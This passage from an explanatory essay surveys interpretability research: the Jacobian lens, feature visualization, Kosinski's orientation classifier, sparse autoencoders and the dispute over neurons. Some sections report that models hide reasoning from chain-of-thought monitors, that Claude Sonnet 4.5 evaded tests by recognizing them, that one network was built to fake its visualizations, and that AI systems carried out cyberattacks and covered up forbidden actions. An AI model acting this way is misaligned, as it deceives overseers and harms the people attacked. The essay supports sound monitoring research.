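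One likely reason is that both verbalizers usually quoted the last token correctly, and a large part of the score seems to depend on that. A verbalizer that began from guesses about the end of the text alone still reached 0.67. False statements might also carry information if they vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. Anthropic's team had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the score only slightly. That makes a code in the exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out information carried by false claims, because translation preserves those claims.

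Training did remove content that was merely useless. When the researchers ended every initial guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 12 percent of the reconstruction training. A high score therefore shows that the text carries information about the activation, which the Berkeley objective could not show. It does not show that the sentences are true. Qwen2.5-7B is small and the experiment used little data, so the problem may be less severe for larger models.

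### Words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no describing model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists words that a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. Two equations define it:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

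In the first equation, h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the earlier activation would change the later one. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 texts gives one fixed matrix per layer, J_ℓ, and filters out effects specific to a single context. The second equation applies this matrix to an activation, rescales the result, and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the most probable words are the readout.

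In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the part of the activation that corresponded to "spider" with the part for "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

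Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also checked whether inserting "ant" had simply also inserted a 6. If so, exchanging the animals should have worked at the same depth in the network as exchanging the numbers directly. It worked at an earlier depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. This is stronger evidence than a sentence that only sounds right, because it predicts how a change inside the model will change the output.

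The lens can show only concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words, and Kuang's "median facial-hair distribution" would at best appear as a few fragments that the reader has to piece together. The readout also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and some readouts make no sense.

The lens's most serious limit is that much of a model's computation doesn't pass through these words. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that training could make a harmful behavior similarly automatic, and the lens might then miss it.

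### Written reasoning in late 2026

The chain of thought is still the easiest of these accounts to read, but it is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If that continues, better models will need to write down less of their reasoning.

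If a model mentions a planted hint in its chain of thought, that is therefore still fairly good evidence that it used the hint, but leaving the hint out was only weak evidence in 2025 that it didn't, and is probably weaker now. Even so, the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

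## Pictures and labels for what a network has learned

Chris Olah showed Kuang a tool that draws what a part of a network responds to, without needing a second network to write explanations. He demonstrated it on a network that had learned to tell dog breeds apart. The picture for one neuron in the top layer was a mash-up of floppy ears and a forlorn expression.

### How feature visualization works

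Researchers call the method feature visualization. It reverses the usual training procedure. In training, a program keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, but here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It starts from random noise and looks for the image

x\* = argmax [a(x) − λ R(x)]

Here a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. At each step, the program works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the total, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. Without any restraint, the result often looks like meaningless static to a person, even though it activates the neuron strongly. A simple penalty adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages speckle. Olah and his colleagues also shifted,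 rotated and resized the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after such changes could build up.

The restraint makes the picture readable by ruling out most of the images that would activate the neuron, so some of what a viewer sees comes from the researcher's choice of penalty.

In 2021 Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether these pictures help people predict what a network will do. They used InceptionV1, an image network from 2014 that Olah's group studied closely. Participants saw reference images that activated one unit of the network very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With feature visualizations, participants were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline,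 participants were right 92 percent of the time and were faster and more confident.

The same group also tested whether visualizations help people identify what activates a unit. A visualization is meant to isolate that cause, while a photograph of a dog also contains grass. The group covered one of two patches of a photograph and asked people which patch mattered more to the unit. People were right 60 percent of the time without help, 68 percent with visualizations, and 66 to 67 percent with other aids such as photographs, so the advantage of visualizations over photographs was negligible.

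The pictures can also mislead. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built into a network a circuit that detected whether an input was a natural photograph or an image produced by optimization. The network processed photographs as before, but its visualizations showed unrelated patterns that the researchers had picked. Even in a network they hadn't altered, they found that visualizations and photographs of the same class led to the same output through rather different processing. Through much of that network, the two were processed little more alike than photographs of unrelated things. The researchers also showed mathematically that finding the input where a function is highest tells you almost nothing about its values elsewhere, unless you already know a lot about the function's shape.

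### What Kosinski's classifier saw

Kuang thought Olah's tool was exactly what Kosinski needed. Kosinski and his co-author Yilun Wang had run 35,326 photographs from dating profiles through a face-recognition network built at Oxford, which turned each face into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression model to predict from those numbers whether the person was looking for a same-sex partner.

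The program scored 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women with five photographs of each person, and 81 and 71 percent with one. Like the scores of Caruana's pneumonia models, these percentages measure how often the program ranks a random pair of people correctly, though Kuang calls them accuracy. In an example from the paper, 70 of 1,000 men were gay, and the 100 men the program ranked most likely to be gay included 47 gay men and 53 straight men.

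Kuang reports that Kosinski looked for the cause by hand, but covering or exaggerating parts of faces was inconclusive. He learned more by averaging the 100 faces that the program rated most likely to be gay or straight. In these averages, the gay men's proportions were slightly more feminine and the lesbians' slightly more masculine. Kosinski took this as possible support for a theory that hormones shape both faces and sexuality.

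In January 2018 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a different explanation of the averaged faces. They noticed glasses, makeup and facial hair, and argued that camera angle could account for the proportions, since a photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. They then surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits, and tested simple rules for telling which of two women was straight and which was lesbian. Picking the one who wore eyeshadow as straight, and choosing at random if both or neither did, was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six yes-or-no questions, on things like long hair, lipstick and glasses, raised this to 70 percent. Kosinski's program, working from a photograph, was right 71 percent of the time.

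In a replication published in 2019, John Leuner collected 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. His version of the network model scored 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women. He then trained a model on pictures so blurred that little remained except brightness and broad areas of color. It still scored 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women, keeping roughly three quarters of the first model's advantage over guessing. But Leuner found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, and his models' predictions held steady when people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or pose. These findings count against part of the 2018 explanation. He left open how much of the signal came from the shape of the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

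Researchers narrowed down the answer with surveys and altered photographs, without having to look inside the network. A picture of what the classifier responded to might have helped at the start. If it had shown glasses, Kosinski would have known to test for them. But such a picture would have been a poor way to discover that blurred color was enough, and he could not have learned from it whether a narrow jaw came from hormones or from the position of the camera. The averaged faces were already pictures, and two groups of researchers interpreted them in opposite ways. I doubt that an odder, machine-made picture would have been as "obvious and intuitive" as Kuang predicted.

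### Labeling neurons automatically

Gunning wanted words as well as pictures. His program helped to fund network dissection, a method that David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2017 for labeling neurons automatically. They assembled 63,305 images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, grass or the color red. For each unit of a network, a program marks the areas where the activation is in its top 0.5 percent, and compares them with the areas people marked for each concept:

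IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the area where the unit is highly active, L is the area showing the concept, and the sums run over all the images. The score is 1 if the areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

That is a low threshold, since a unit can get the label "lamp" when only a twentieth of the combined area overlaps. The method is also limited by its list of concepts. If a network recognized the Red Sox by their beards and the list had no entry for beards, the unit that detected beards would get a different label or none.

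Still, some of the labels predicted what the network would do. In 2020 the MIT group switched off the four units that mattered most for ski resorts in a network that recognizes scenes. Those units had labels such as "snow" and "mountain," and without them the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81 to 64 percent.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Other neurons seemed not to fit any single label. In 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A label that mentions only cats will be wrong when the neuron responds to a car.

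The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this could work, using a tiny network that squeezes five features into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the five features, W compresses them into two numbers, Wᵀ expands them again, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but when each was rarely present, it kept all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions interfere with one another, but this rarely does harm if two features seldom appear at once. Each of the two numbers then carries a mixture of features, so neither has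 a simple label.

If real networks do this, researchers have to separate the features before they can label them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for this purpose. It rewrites an activation list x as a much longer list f, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training makes L small. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt list x̂, and the second penalizes having many active features. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and looks for what they share.

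In 2023 Anthropic researchers tried this on a small language model and rated how well people could interpret the results, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, compared with 0 for the median neuron. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. Anthropic released a version of Claude with this feature fixed at an artificially high level. This version constantly brought up the bridge and sometimes said it was the bridge.

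The labeled features left out information that was important to the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### What researchers used the labels for

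Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested them on practical tasks. One task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the training examples did not cover. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar disguises, but in March 2025 it reported that a linear probe, which gives every activation a weight and adds up the results, did better.

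Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the change of strategy that followed. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it works. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

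Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behavior in some existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

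Gunning had hoped that labeled concepts could be used for reasoning, like the rules in an expert system. The closest attempt is probably the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020. It first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then uses only those to predict the species. A person can correct a concept and see the answer change. But people have to supply the labels before training, whereas Gunning wanted to find and label concepts that a network had already learned on its own.

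Researchers have mostly used labels found that way to monitor, steer and investigate models. In some experiments, such as the one that replaced "spider" with "ant" using the Jacobian lens, the labels revealed steps in the model's own reasoning. This helps researchers, but it doesn't give the model a set of rules to reason with.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former collaborator of Olah's, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. For the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he went back to InceptionV1 and the examples that had convinced him of superposition. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. He also found that no later neuron recovers the car feature that, in another famous example, the network seemed to store among several dog neurons.

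Cammarata blames much of the remaining mess on InceptionV1's design. He trained an improved version of the same size on the same data, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things together.

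In a language model, a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side is called a pole. He reports that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable. Tools have improved since then, but he acknowledges that the percentage also depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He counts this as one job that grew, but someone else might count three.

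Two later studies tested parts of this. In one, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. Using short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations. The study also found that some neurons really were polysemantic.

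The other study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship program and looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 added the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its activations alone would make it look like a clear case of polysemanticity. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

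Critics doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Potts had earlier written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

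The 90 percent and the 0.01 percent don't conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that a short description mostly fits. A description like "the Titanic" tells you roughly when a neuron is active, but not how its weights make it active or how it works with the other neurons to produce an answer. Hilton's figure is about that whole computation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with 15,360 weights, and someone could label nearly every neuron and still have no idea why the model wrote a particular line of code. Neither number comes from an agreed scale, and Hilton's is best read as meaning "almost nothing".

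### The field at the end of 2026

Even if labels are far from a full explanation, they may still be good enough to make models safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They cover editing a model's knowledge, steering the model and monitoring it, and they treat interpretability as one method among many, to be combined with behavioral tests. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioral tests miss. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence that a model is safe.

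Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior.

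One reason is the decline in visible reasoning, which Anthropic also observed in Claude Mythos 5.2. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.
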